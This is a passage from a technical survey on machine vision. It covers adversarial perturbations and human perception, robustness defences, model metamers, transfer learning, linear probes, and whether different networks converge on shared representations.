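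The result resolves part of the puzzle, since human recognition is less stable than researchers had believed. It is still fairly stable, as people needed a perturbation about twice as large as a comparable robust network did for the same disruption. Single IT sites, however, were slightly more sensitive than the units of such networks. Something between these neurons and behaviour may therefore reduce the effect of perturbations, though the two experiments differ in species, task and range of perturbation sizes.

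Smaller perturbations also affect people, but only slightly. Veerabadran and colleagues showed volunteers two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat, although the photograph showed nothing like a cat. One version had a perturbation designed to make a set of networks classify the image as a cat. The other had a mirror image of that perturbation, or one aimed at a different category. With changes of at most 2 to 16 brightness steps per pixel value, people picked the version perturbed towards the category they were asked about roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance, on average. Nearly 400 people took part in each of the three experiments, and the effect appeared for every target category.

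So people do respond to the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, but give them far less weight than networks do. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that perturbations influence people more when they come from networks that rely more on shape.

Such experiments can easily overstate how well people and networks agree, as an earlier dispute showed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that people could often guess which wrong label a network had given to an image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly across people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and similar cues, which the short list of possible answers made easier. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance.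 The mirrored perturbations in the 2023 experiments guard against some of these problems because they have the same colours and contrast as the originals.

### A defence inspired by eye movements

If something in biological vision makes recognition stable, engineers might be able to copy it. Human eyes move constantly and see sharply only at the centre of gaze, so the brain receives many shifted and differently blurred versions of an object. In 2020, Reddy and colleagues imitated the retina's uneven sampling and averaged a network's outputs over five points of gaze. This made the network more robust to small perturbations, though less so than adversarial training did, and on CIFAR-10 the benefit vanished for larger perturbations.

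In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a network several copies of each image at once, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and then enlarged, with random shifts, noise and changes of colour. They also combined predictions from several layers, because they had noticed that when a perturbation changes the final classification from "dog" to "car", the features in earlier layers still look mostly dog-like. They reported that, without adversarial training, the network's accuracy under attack rivalled that of the best adversarially trained networks.

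In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the system with the released code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset. The limit in every attack below was 8/255.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Under standard attacks, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported | about 72 | about 48 |
| Under standard attacks, as Zhang and colleagues measured | 61.8 | 47.9 |
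| Under attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| On unaltered images | 88.9 | 64.1 |

The defence had mostly made harmful perturbations harder for the standard attacks to find. The first two rows differ partly because Fort and Lakshminarayanan got their best results from larger networks that they did not release, so the re-evaluation does not cover them. Fort also found a bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report that had allowed perturbations larger than the stated limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected it, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

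Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own system is a counterexample to their proposal that a network is robust if the perturbations that fool it look meaningful to people. When a program starts from a blank image and changes it to maximise the network's score for "cat", the result has the features of a cat, yet small perturbations still fool the network. A network can therefore have some features that make sense to people and others that don't.

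### Different images, same features

A network can also have the opposite fault, treating images as equivalent when it should distinguish them. This is harder to notice because the network's answers can all be correct. A ResNet-50 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features, so a great many images must produce almost the same features. Some of this overlap is necessary for recognition, since dogs in different poses should all count as dogs.

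Two stimuli that differ physically but look or sound the same to an observer are called *metamers*. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They start from random static $x'$ and repeatedly adjust it to reduce the distance between its features in a chosen layer $l$ and those of a natural image $x$:

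$$\min_{x'} \; \frac{\lVert h_l(x') - h_l(x) \rVert}{\lVert h_l(x) \rVert}$$

The weights stay fixed. Once the features match in layer $l$, they also match in every later layer, because each layer receives only the output of the one before. The researchers kept a metamer only if its features matched the original's far better than the features of random pairs of images matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

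They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. Across ten visual networks, people easily recognised metamers made from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell for metamers from deeper layers and was close to chance for those from the last layers. Many of these looked like static, although the networks, by design, still recognised them.

The same pattern appeared in hearing. Two networks with a simulated cochlea as their first stage had learned to identify the middle word of a two-second recording. When people chose among 793 words, they recognised metamers from early layers much better than those from late layers. Many of the late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

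Neither training without labels nor training on the repainted photographs that raise shape bias solved the problem. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in both vision and hearing, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Even so, people recognised late-layer metamers from every network less well than natural images or sounds.

More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained visual networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed its features before reducing their resolution, and the other had a first stage modelled on V1. People recognised metamers from the smoothing network much better, mainly those from its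 middle layers. A network can be robust to tiny changes in an image and still be insensitive to large differences that matter to people.

Like people, networks usually failed to recognise late-layer metamers generated from other networks. If recognising objects required ignoring the differences between a metamer and the original image, other networks should have ignored them too. Much of what a network discards therefore seems to be peculiar to that network. The metamers that other networks recognised best were also the ones that people recognised best, and adversarially training the network used to generate the metamers made them easier for both to recognise.

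People might also have private invariances, but nobody can test this because nobody can compute a metamer for a human brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such invariances are unavoidable, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks. Their result shows that a recognition system can have fewer of them, but not how many a brain has. Passing the metamer test would also prove little by itself, because a system that copied its input would pass perfectly.

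If each network discards different information, an image that matches the features of several networks should keep more of what matters for recognition. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested this by switching between networks every few steps while adjusting the image. The resulting metamers were more recognisable to people than those made from the late layers of one network.

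## Reusing features on new tasks and domains

A network discards much of each image as it computes its answer, so its features may lack information that a new task needs. A hospital with 2,000 labelled chest X-rays has too few to train a large network from scratch, but it can reuse an existing one in three main ways.

A linear probe leaves the network's weights frozen, so if it predicts the disease well, the features already carry information about the disease in a form that a weighted sum can use.

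*Fine-tuning* continues training the network's weights on the X-rays. If this works, the old weights were a usable starting point, but the features that detect the disease may be new.

In zero-shot classification, a network like CLIP gets no further training on X-rays and instead matches each one to descriptions such as "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia". If this works, the network's earlier training had already linked such images with such words, perhaps because the training data included similar X-rays with captions. The dispute over CLIP and sketches raises much the same question. Failure is harder to interpret, because the features might separate sick from healthy lungs well while the descriptions fit the images badly.

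### Copying layers from one network to another

The first layer of almost any network trained on photographs responds to edges and patches of colour, while the last layer is specific to the labels the network was trained to predict. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) investigated where in the network features change from general to specific in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*

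"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two tasks, A and B, with 500 categories and about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. It then copied the first $n$ layers of network A, froze them, added layers with random weights on top, and trained the added layers on task B. If the resulting network is as accurate as the original network B, the copied features are as useful for task B as those network B learned.

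If accuracy falls, there are two possible reasons. Network A's features may be too specific to A's categories. But cutting a network in two can also do harm by itself. Neighbouring layers learn together and come to depend on each other (*co-adaptation*), and new upper layers may not find their way back to a combination that worked. The researchers therefore ran a control in which they copied the first $n$ layers of network B, froze them, and retrained the upper layers on B again. The task stays the same here, so any loss must come from breaking up co-adapted layers. The total loss then splits into two parts:

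$$a_B - a_{A \to B} = \underbrace{(a_B - a_{B \to B})}_{\text{co-adaptation}} + \underbrace{(a_{B \to B} - a_{A \to B})}_{\text{specificity}}$$

Here $a_B$ is the accuracy of the original network B (62.5%), $a_{B \to B}$ is that of the control, and $a_{A \to B}$ is that of the network with layers from A.

The first two layers transferred with almost no loss in performance. When the network was cut after layer 3, 4 or 5, most of the loss was due to co-adaptation, and the control network also performed worse. When it was cut after layer 6 or 7, the control performed almost normally, and most of the loss was due to specificity. So when features from a middle layer transfer badly, they are not necessarily too specialised.

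The random split made the two tasks quite similar. ImageNet has 13 categories of cat, for instance, so each task got about six or seven, and a cat feature learned on A was useful for B. To make the tasks less similar, the researchers put 551 categories of man-made things in one and 449 categories of natural things in the other. Copying all seven layers now lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. Even so, features from the distant task were much better than random ones. With three or more layers of random weights, accuracy was close to chance, although training did not converge properly and other settings might have done better.

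Fine-tuning the copied layers instead of freezing them removed the losses and made the networks 1.6 points more accurate on average than those trained on B alone. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because control networks that started from B's own weights and trained for just as long did not improve in this way. The benefit of training on A first lasted through fine-tuning, even though B had 645,000 images.

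All of this concerns new categories in the same kind of photograph. The experiment did not test new kinds of image.

### Choosing a network to reuse

By the late 2010s, engineers could choose from many ImageNet-trained networks and usually assumed that the most accurate would also be the best to reuse. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested this assumption in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, using 16 networks and 12 datasets. ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on the new tasks ($r = 0.99$ for frozen features and $0.96$ after fine-tuning).

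The result for frozen features depended heavily on how the networks had been trained. Several common forms of regularisation, which discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely, raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks. So when two networks were trained differently, the one with the higher ImageNet score may have frozen features that transfer less well. Pretraining on ImageNet barely helped on two small datasets that required fine distinctions.

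In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found that pretraining on ImageNet gave little benefit on two large medical imaging tasks. Small, simple networks did about as well as the standard ImageNet designs. Some of the differences pretraining made came from the standard networks being much larger than necessary, not from sophisticated reuse of features. The scale of the pretrained weights also helps training, whatever features those weights encode. So even when fine-tuning from ImageNet works better than training from scratch, the reused features may not be the reason.

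The size of the medical datasets probably matters here. As Yosinski and colleagues pointed out, a network with enough data for the new task can relearn the low-level filters.

### Frozen features on medical and satellite images

DINOv3, a more recent source network, learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels, and its largest version has 7 billion weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, froze three smaller versions and trained simple classifiers and other lightweight readouts on their features. The tasks included finding pneumonia in chest X-rays, 18 kinds of abnormality in CT scans, and tumours in microscope slides of lymph nodes. DINOv3 takes one colour image at a time, so the researchers copied each grey image into all three colour channels and processed the scans slice by slice.

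On several tasks, DINOv3 features beat models built for medicine, including BiomedCLIP, which was trained on captioned medical images from research articles. They did worse on microscope slides of whole tissue samples, electron microscopy, and PET scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. Visual distance from the training images does not predict success very well, since the features did better on X-rays, which also look nothing like everyday photographs. Larger versions of DINOv3 and finer input resolution did not reliably improve results.

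This is compatible with *Transfusion* because the two studies made different comparisons. Raghu and colleagues tested whether ImageNet weights improve on training from scratch when medical images are plentiful. The DINOv3 benchmark compared frozen features with those of other pretrained models. General features can beat the available medical ones and still improve little on training from scratch for a hospital with a million labelled scans.

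The satellite results are stronger. *DINOv3* reports that its frozen models set new records on 12 of 15 tasks, such as classifying land and outlining objects. They used only the red, green and blue channels, while some earlier models used six or more spectral bands and were fine-tuned for each task. The developers trained one version on satellite images and another on web images, and the web version was as good or better on many of the tasks. *DINO Soars* (2026) states that the satellite version does not match the web version on GEO-Bench, a standard collection of such tests.

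A broad training set can evidently be more useful than one that resembles the target. But the distance between training and test images is harder to judge here than in the experiment with natural and man-made objects, where the researchers controlled the split. A collection of 1.7 billion images could well include some aerial photographs. Medical benchmarks have mostly tested the versions trained on everyday images, as *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026) notes, so they provide little evidence about whether another source of training images would suit medicine better.

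### How fine-tuning can damage features

If a hospital has enough labelled images, fine-tuning usually works better than a linear probe on new images from the same hospital. But Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that fine-tuning can make a network worse on shifted data, such as images from another hospital, even if its original features were good.

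They illustrate the reason with a network that has only two inputs, and a version with numbers shows how it works. Let $x_1$ describe an image's texture and $x_2$ its outline. The network combines them into one feature and multiplies it by a readout weight $v$:

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

Suppose pretraining gave $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the correct output for the new task is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained feature then requires no change, and setting $v = 2$ gives the correct output. Suppose also that the training images for the new task vary only in texture, so $x_2$ is always 0.

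A linear probe keeps $b_1$ and $b_2$ fixed and learns $v = 2$, which is correct for every image, including those that vary in outline. Fine-tuning allows $v$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ to change together. If $v$ starts at 0 and the steps are very small, training raises $v$ and $b_1$ until their product is 2, at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. But $b_2$ doesn't change, because its gradient is proportional to $x_2$, which is 0 in every training image. The final network computes roughly $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is correct on all the training images but wrong when the outline varies.

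The damage happens because $v$ starts at the wrong value, so the remedy is to train the probe first and then fine-tune. In the example, training the probe sets $v$ to 2, so the training error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, in two-layer linear networks with perfect pretrained features, fine-tuning from a random readout always leaves some error on shifted data.

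They also tested real networks on ten shifts between training and test data. In one, the training images were satellite pictures of North America and the test images were of Africa and Europe. Other shifts were from sketches to photographs and paintings, or from black bears to polar bears. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Same kind of image as in training | Shifted images |
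|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Probe first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were two test sets that closely resemble the training data. Fine-tuning can also do better when the pretrained features are poor. Stopping fine-tuning early did not remove its disadvantage on shifted data, even when the researchers used that data to choose when to stop.

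The evidence for the mechanism is less clear than the evidence for the effect. In the example, the features of shifted images do not change at all. In a real network trained to recognise animals, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images by 0.0167 on average and those of ordinary images by 0.0188. The difference is in the predicted direction but not large. Training the probe first reduced both movements about twentyfold, which fits the theory better.

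### Drawings and the choice of layer

Another way to protect pretrained features is to change only the later layers. Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020), in *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, tried this with VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They prepared 42 objects in three forms: a photograph, a line drawing that kept the exact shape, and a highly simplified sketch that also changed the shape. People named nearly all of them correctly, though slightly fewer of the sketches. The network did well on the photographs but poorly on the drawings and sketches.

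The researchers used *representational similarity analysis* to find where the network went wrong. They measured how much the network's features differed between each pair of objects, once for photographs and once for drawings, and correlated the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that objects with similar features in photographs also have similar features in drawings. The correlation was high in the middle layers but fell sharply in the later ones, so the later layers lost the structure that photographs and drawings had shared.

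Singer and colleagues then froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest on about 50,000 drawings from the web. Recognition of drawings rose to about the level of photographs, but recognition of sketches remained poor. Training on artistically repainted photographs, which raises shape bias, also helped with drawings but not with sketches. This may be because a line drawing keeps the outlines that the early features respond to, while a sketch distorts them. They note that training on more abstract sketches might still help.

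If the later layers are the problem, a linear probe on an earlier layer might avoid it without retraining the network. Skean and colleagues (2025) found that for most vision transformers the last layer was the best one to probe, but they tested on ImageNet, which the networks had been pretrained on. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues probed every layer of one vision transformer on 11 other datasets (*Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, 2026). On the datasets they judged furthest from the network's training data, the middle layers gave better results than the last. When they fine-tuned the network on each dataset before probing it, the last layer was always best.

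Accuracy also depends on where in a layer the features are read. In each transformer layer, or *block*, the patches first exchange information through self-attention, and a feedforward part then processes each patch separately. The feedforward part normalises the features, expands them to four times as many numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses them back to the original size. Researchers usually probe the block's output. The table shows accuracy in percent at three places in the block, using the best layer for each.

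| Dataset | Block output | Normalised input to the feedforward part | After the nonlinear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 85.3 |
| Pets | 89.2 | 89.5 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.8 | 67.8 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.8 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| Sketches | 33.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 |

The expanded features were best on seven of the 11 datasets (the five corrupted ones, clip art and sketches). They were clearly worse on some of the easy datasets and did badly in the final layers. Odonnat and colleagues therefore recommend the normalised input as a safer choice when the amount of shift is unknown, though its advantage over the block output is tiny.

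Part of the gain may come simply from giving the probe four times as many numbers. The researchers also had no direct measure of shift. They ranked the datasets by how well a fine-tuned network did on them, so a dataset that was merely difficult would count as strongly shifted. They tested only one network, with 86 million weights. Still, their result agrees with those for VGG-16 and the eight-layer network of 2014, where the last layers were also the most specialised.

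### What a successful linear probe shows

Many of these results rest on linear probes, whose scores depend on how the classifier is trained as well as on the features. In *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited*, Kumar, Karhana and colleagues (2026) compressed frozen features to the directions that best separate the average images of each class before training the classifier. On broad categories, this raised accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 4.5 points. Because the compression is linear, an equally good linear classifier must have existed for the full features, but ordinary training had not found it. With 200 species of bird, the same step lowered accuracy, probably because it discarded small details such as beak shape.

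Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a high probe score does not show that a network organises its features around the property the probe predicts. A network with random weights computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of an image. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them will closely approximate almost any smooth property of the image, even though the network has learned nothing.

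One proposal is to predict the features from the property, as well as the property from the features, to measure how much of the variance in the features the property explains. Suppose a network has 200 features with equal variance. Two of them give an object's position, and the other 198 are unrelated to it. A probe recovers the position perfectly, but position explains only 1% of the variance in the features.

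The researchers generated simple scenes with four people and two animals, and drew each layout in two styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West. They trained probes on DINOv3's features to predict the 12 numbers that give the positions. They also trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, to see whether the same directions encode position in both.

| Measure | DINOv3 | Same network, random weights |
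|---|---|---|
| Variance in position that the probe explains | 91% | 66% |
| Variance in features that position explains | 19% | 2% |
| Correlation across styles, one direction | 0.381 | 0.074 |
| Correlation across styles, other direction | 0.533 | 0.099 |

The random network scores fairly well on the probe's ordinary measure, but the other measures clearly separate it from DINOv3. Position is represented by 12 numbers, and no 12 numbers could linearly explain more than about 60% of the variance in DINOv3's features. Position explains only about a third of that maximum. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 lies somewhere between a random network and one organised around position.

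The researchers regard the transfer across styles as their strongest evidence that DINOv3 has learned position itself, because its advantage over random weights persists when the style changes. That seems right, but the absolute figures are low. The correlation was about 0.94 within a single style, whereas the transferred probe explained only 16% of the variance in position in one direction and 31% in the other, even after the researchers corrected for differences in scale. A robot that used such a probe to locate objects would do badly when the scenery changed. The advantage also does not hold for every network. Across styles, CLIP was barely better than its random version, at 0.34 against 0.31, and a ResNet-50 was worse than its random version, at 0.27 against 0.46.

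The backward measure has problems too. On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of single objects against plain backgrounds, the known properties explained 67% of the variance in a random network's features and 11% in DINOv3's. In such simple pictures, an object's size and colour account for most of the variation in the pixels, so a network that barely changes the image scores well. A low value is also not necessarily a fault. Probes recovered position more accurately from the large version of DINOv3 than from the small one, although the share of variance that position explained was lower in the large version (17%, compared with 26%). Features that serve many tasks must also encode much besides position.

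## Whether different networks learn the same features

The metamers of Feather and colleagues suggest that much of the information a network discards is specific to that network. Networks may be more alike in the information they keep. If networks with different designs and training data learn the same features, those features probably reflect something about the world, and people may have similar ones because they learn from the same world.

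### Two hypotheses about convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their features approach a single statistical model of reality, whatever data and objectives they were trained on. A photograph of a dog on a beach and its caption are two partial records of the same event, so a vision network and a language network should both learn to place similar events close together. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

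Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to learn the same features. Each additional task a network must perform leaves fewer features that suit all its tasks. Larger networks can compute more functions, so a good common solution is more likely to be among them. Finally, deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. But Huh and colleagues note that this convergence is limited because different sensors capture different information. For example, touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

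John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes in his *natural abstraction hypothesis* that most of the physical world has short summaries, that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones, and that these roughly correspond to the concepts people use. For example, a litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but almost everything about it that matters from a distance follows from a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth's hypothesis is about the information that learners retain, while the Platonic hypothesis is about which inputs they represent as similar. Two networks could both record a dog's position but give it very different weight, so similarity scores between networks test Wentworth's claim only indirectly.

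If either hypothesis is true, a capable agent's concept of "person" is more likely to cover roughly what people mean by the word, and methods for finding a concept in one network might also work in another. If both are false, researchers may have to start again with each new system.

### Comparing features that share no axes

The 300th unit of one network has no particular counterpart in another, and the two networks may have different numbers of units. Researchers therefore compare relations between inputs. They give both networks the same $n$ images and calculate a table of similarities for each network, where $h(x_i)$ is the list of features for image $i$:

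$$K_{ij} = h(x_i) \cdot h(x_j)$$

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the two whole tables. It first subtracts each feature's average over the images, which gives centred tables $\bar{K}^A$ and $\bar{K}^B$, and then computes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \bar{K}^A_{ij} \bar{K}^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (\bar{K}^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (\bar{K}^B_{ij})^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the tables are the same apart from an overall scale.

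*Mutual nearest neighbours* uses only the information about which items lie close together. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in network A, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \right|$$

Suppose two networks each describe five items by a single number, and $k = 2$.

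| Item | Value in A | Nearest two in A | Value in B | Nearest two in B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | wolf, cat | 1 | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | dog, cat | 4 | truck, dog | 1 |
| Cat | 3 | wolf, dog | 0 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | 10 | truck, cat | 9 | truck, wolf | 1 |
| Truck | 12 | car, cat | 6 | wolf, car | 1 |

The networks have 7 of 10 neighbours in common, so the score is 0.7. Random neighbours would give 0.5 on average, because each item has only four others to choose from. CKA for the same values is 0.60. (With one feature per network, it equals the squared correlation.)

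The two measures respond to different changes. Moving both vehicles another 100 units away from the animals in network A would not change any of its neighbour lists. The neighbour score between the old and new versions of A would therefore be 1, but their CKA would be 0.95.

Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual neighbours to measure how similar models were. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of new tasks were more similar to each other. To compare vision with language, the researchers gave images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it had in common with the vision models. CLIP, which learns from captions, matched the language models best, and fine-tuning it on ImageNet reduced the match.

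Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, measured how much an image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two models in 15 pairs of vision and language models. The median overlap was 9.1% with 256 images and 0.85% with 16,384. Chance would give about 3.9% and 0.06%, so the models have something in common, but most of their neighbours differ. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the image, which makes the comparison finer. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly constant.

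### Correcting for size and choice of layer

Measured similarity could also rise with network size because of a statistical artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can get higher scores without being more alike.

One is width. If researchers shuffle the captions, so that they no longer belong to the images, CKA does not fall to zero. Its average is

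$$\frac{\sqrt{p_A\, p_B}}{n-1}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the two networks' features vary. With 1,024 images, the chance level is about 0.10 if both networks have 100 effective dimensions, and 0.39 if both have 400. The chance level of mutual neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on the network.

Depth can also inflate the measured similarity between two networks. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and the more comparisons there are, the higher the best score will be by luck.

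Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions many times and repeating the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for mutual neighbours stayed near 0.85, but the distances did not match, even between close neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

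You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once, because mutual neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They tested a measure that is global but ignores distances. For each network they found the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also grew with ability after calibration, but the growth weakened when they required the shared links to have similar lengths. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one.

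Shi and colleagues mainly object that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the threshold for the best match depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the ones that match best. Suppose the best match rises from 0.30 in a small model to 0.36 in a large one, at layers where the threshold would be 0.08 in both. Calibrated at those layers, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.30. But if some other layer raises the overall threshold from 0.10 in the small model to 0.20 in the large one, the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.20.

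The table shows how strongly the best CKA match correlates with model size within each of four families of language models, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, the only family where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers chose either the middle or the last layers in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family.

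These results reopen the question of global convergence but do not settle it. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best pair also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the features. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each list of features to length 1. Without the clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ's middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual neighbours. Neighbour overlap can therefore also depend on a technical choice, although it is less sensitive to a network's width.

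### Similarity without learning

Networks can also have similar representations because they have similar architectures. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 between the trained models and 0.864 between versions with random weights. The overlap in mutual neighbours was also lower for the trained models (0.435) than for the random ones (0.592). Chance would give an overlap of less than 0.01, so the features' high dimensionality cannot explain the neighbour result.

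All the models are transformers, and Usama and Chang argue that this shared design makes them similar at the start and that training then drives them apart. Since design alone is evidently enough to produce high similarity, a high score between two trained transformers is weak evidence that they have learned the same thing, unless it is compared with scores for untrained ones.

This doesn't show that training moves networks away from a common model of reality. Random layers tend to preserve similarities already present in the input, so untrained networks may match because they all receive the same text and change it little. Training could replace this crude match with a smaller but more meaningful one. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the same paper reports scores of 0.83 to 0.90 for trained models in its other comparisons. A shared transformer design could not easily explain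 why more capable language models have more in common with vision models.

### The dimensions that vision networks share

A single score for two networks cannot distinguish a moderate match everywhere from a close match on a few features. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked at the features one direction at a time. They split the activity of each layer into *principal components*, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. For each direction $d$, they tried to predict its values from another network's features with a weighted sum, and measured the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual values on held-out images. They repeated this with $m$ other networks and took the median:

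$$\text{universality}(d) = \text{median}(r_{d,1}, \ldots, r_{d,m})$$

They measured similarity to the brain in the same way, predicting each direction from the fMRI responses of eight people to 872 photographs.

Most of the more than 200,000 directions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain, but a small number were both highly universal and highly similar to the brain. This held for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for networks of 19 designs, and for networks with the same design but nine different training tasks. The correlation between universality and brain similarity ranged from 0.61 to 0.68. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 when Chen and Bonner controlled for the tendency of high-variance directions to score well on both.

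Next, they reduced each network to its ten most universal directions, and then to five. The networks' similarity to the visual cortex, measured by representational similarity analysis, barely changed and on average rose slightly. A few common directions therefore account for most of what this standard measure detects. The measure is almost insensitive to everything else in a network, including features that might determine how the network behaves on unusual images.

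Untrained networks also had shared directions, but these were much less similar to the brain and mostly encoded coarse patterns of light and dark. In trained networks, the 100 most universal directions near the output grouped images by content, such as people, food and sport. Shared design alone cannot explain these directions, but similar training data might, since nearly all the networks learned from natural photographs. However, a preliminary test with networks trained on faces, places or objects also found some shared directions.

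In the follow-up, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026), Mahner, Roth and colleagues examined what the common dimensions encode. They gave 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 vision models. They broke down each model's table of similarities between pictures into 50 dimensions, each giving every picture a value of zero or more, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in other models. Volunteers then looked at the pictures with the highest values on each of about a thousand of these dimensions. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but only 4% of the most universal ones. They judged that 80% of the most universal dimensions reflected the kind of object, sometimes together with visual properties such as colour.

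Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in macaque IT ($r = 0.74$) and people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out ($r = 0.76$). The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of these judgements, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% by chance.

This does not necessarily conflict with Loke and colleagues' evidence that networks and brains match through texture. A dimension that groups animals together may do so because of their fur, and the volunteers saw only which pictures scored highly, not which part of each picture mattered.

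Two results count against a strong Platonic reading. Universality had no reliable relation to a model's size or ImageNet accuracy, whereas Huh and colleagues expect more capable models to be more alike. The highest universality score was 0.54, where 1 means every other model has the same dimension. Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as far from complete. Dimensions found in only one model contributed as much to its table of similarities as the universal ones did.

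### Shared errors and shortcuts

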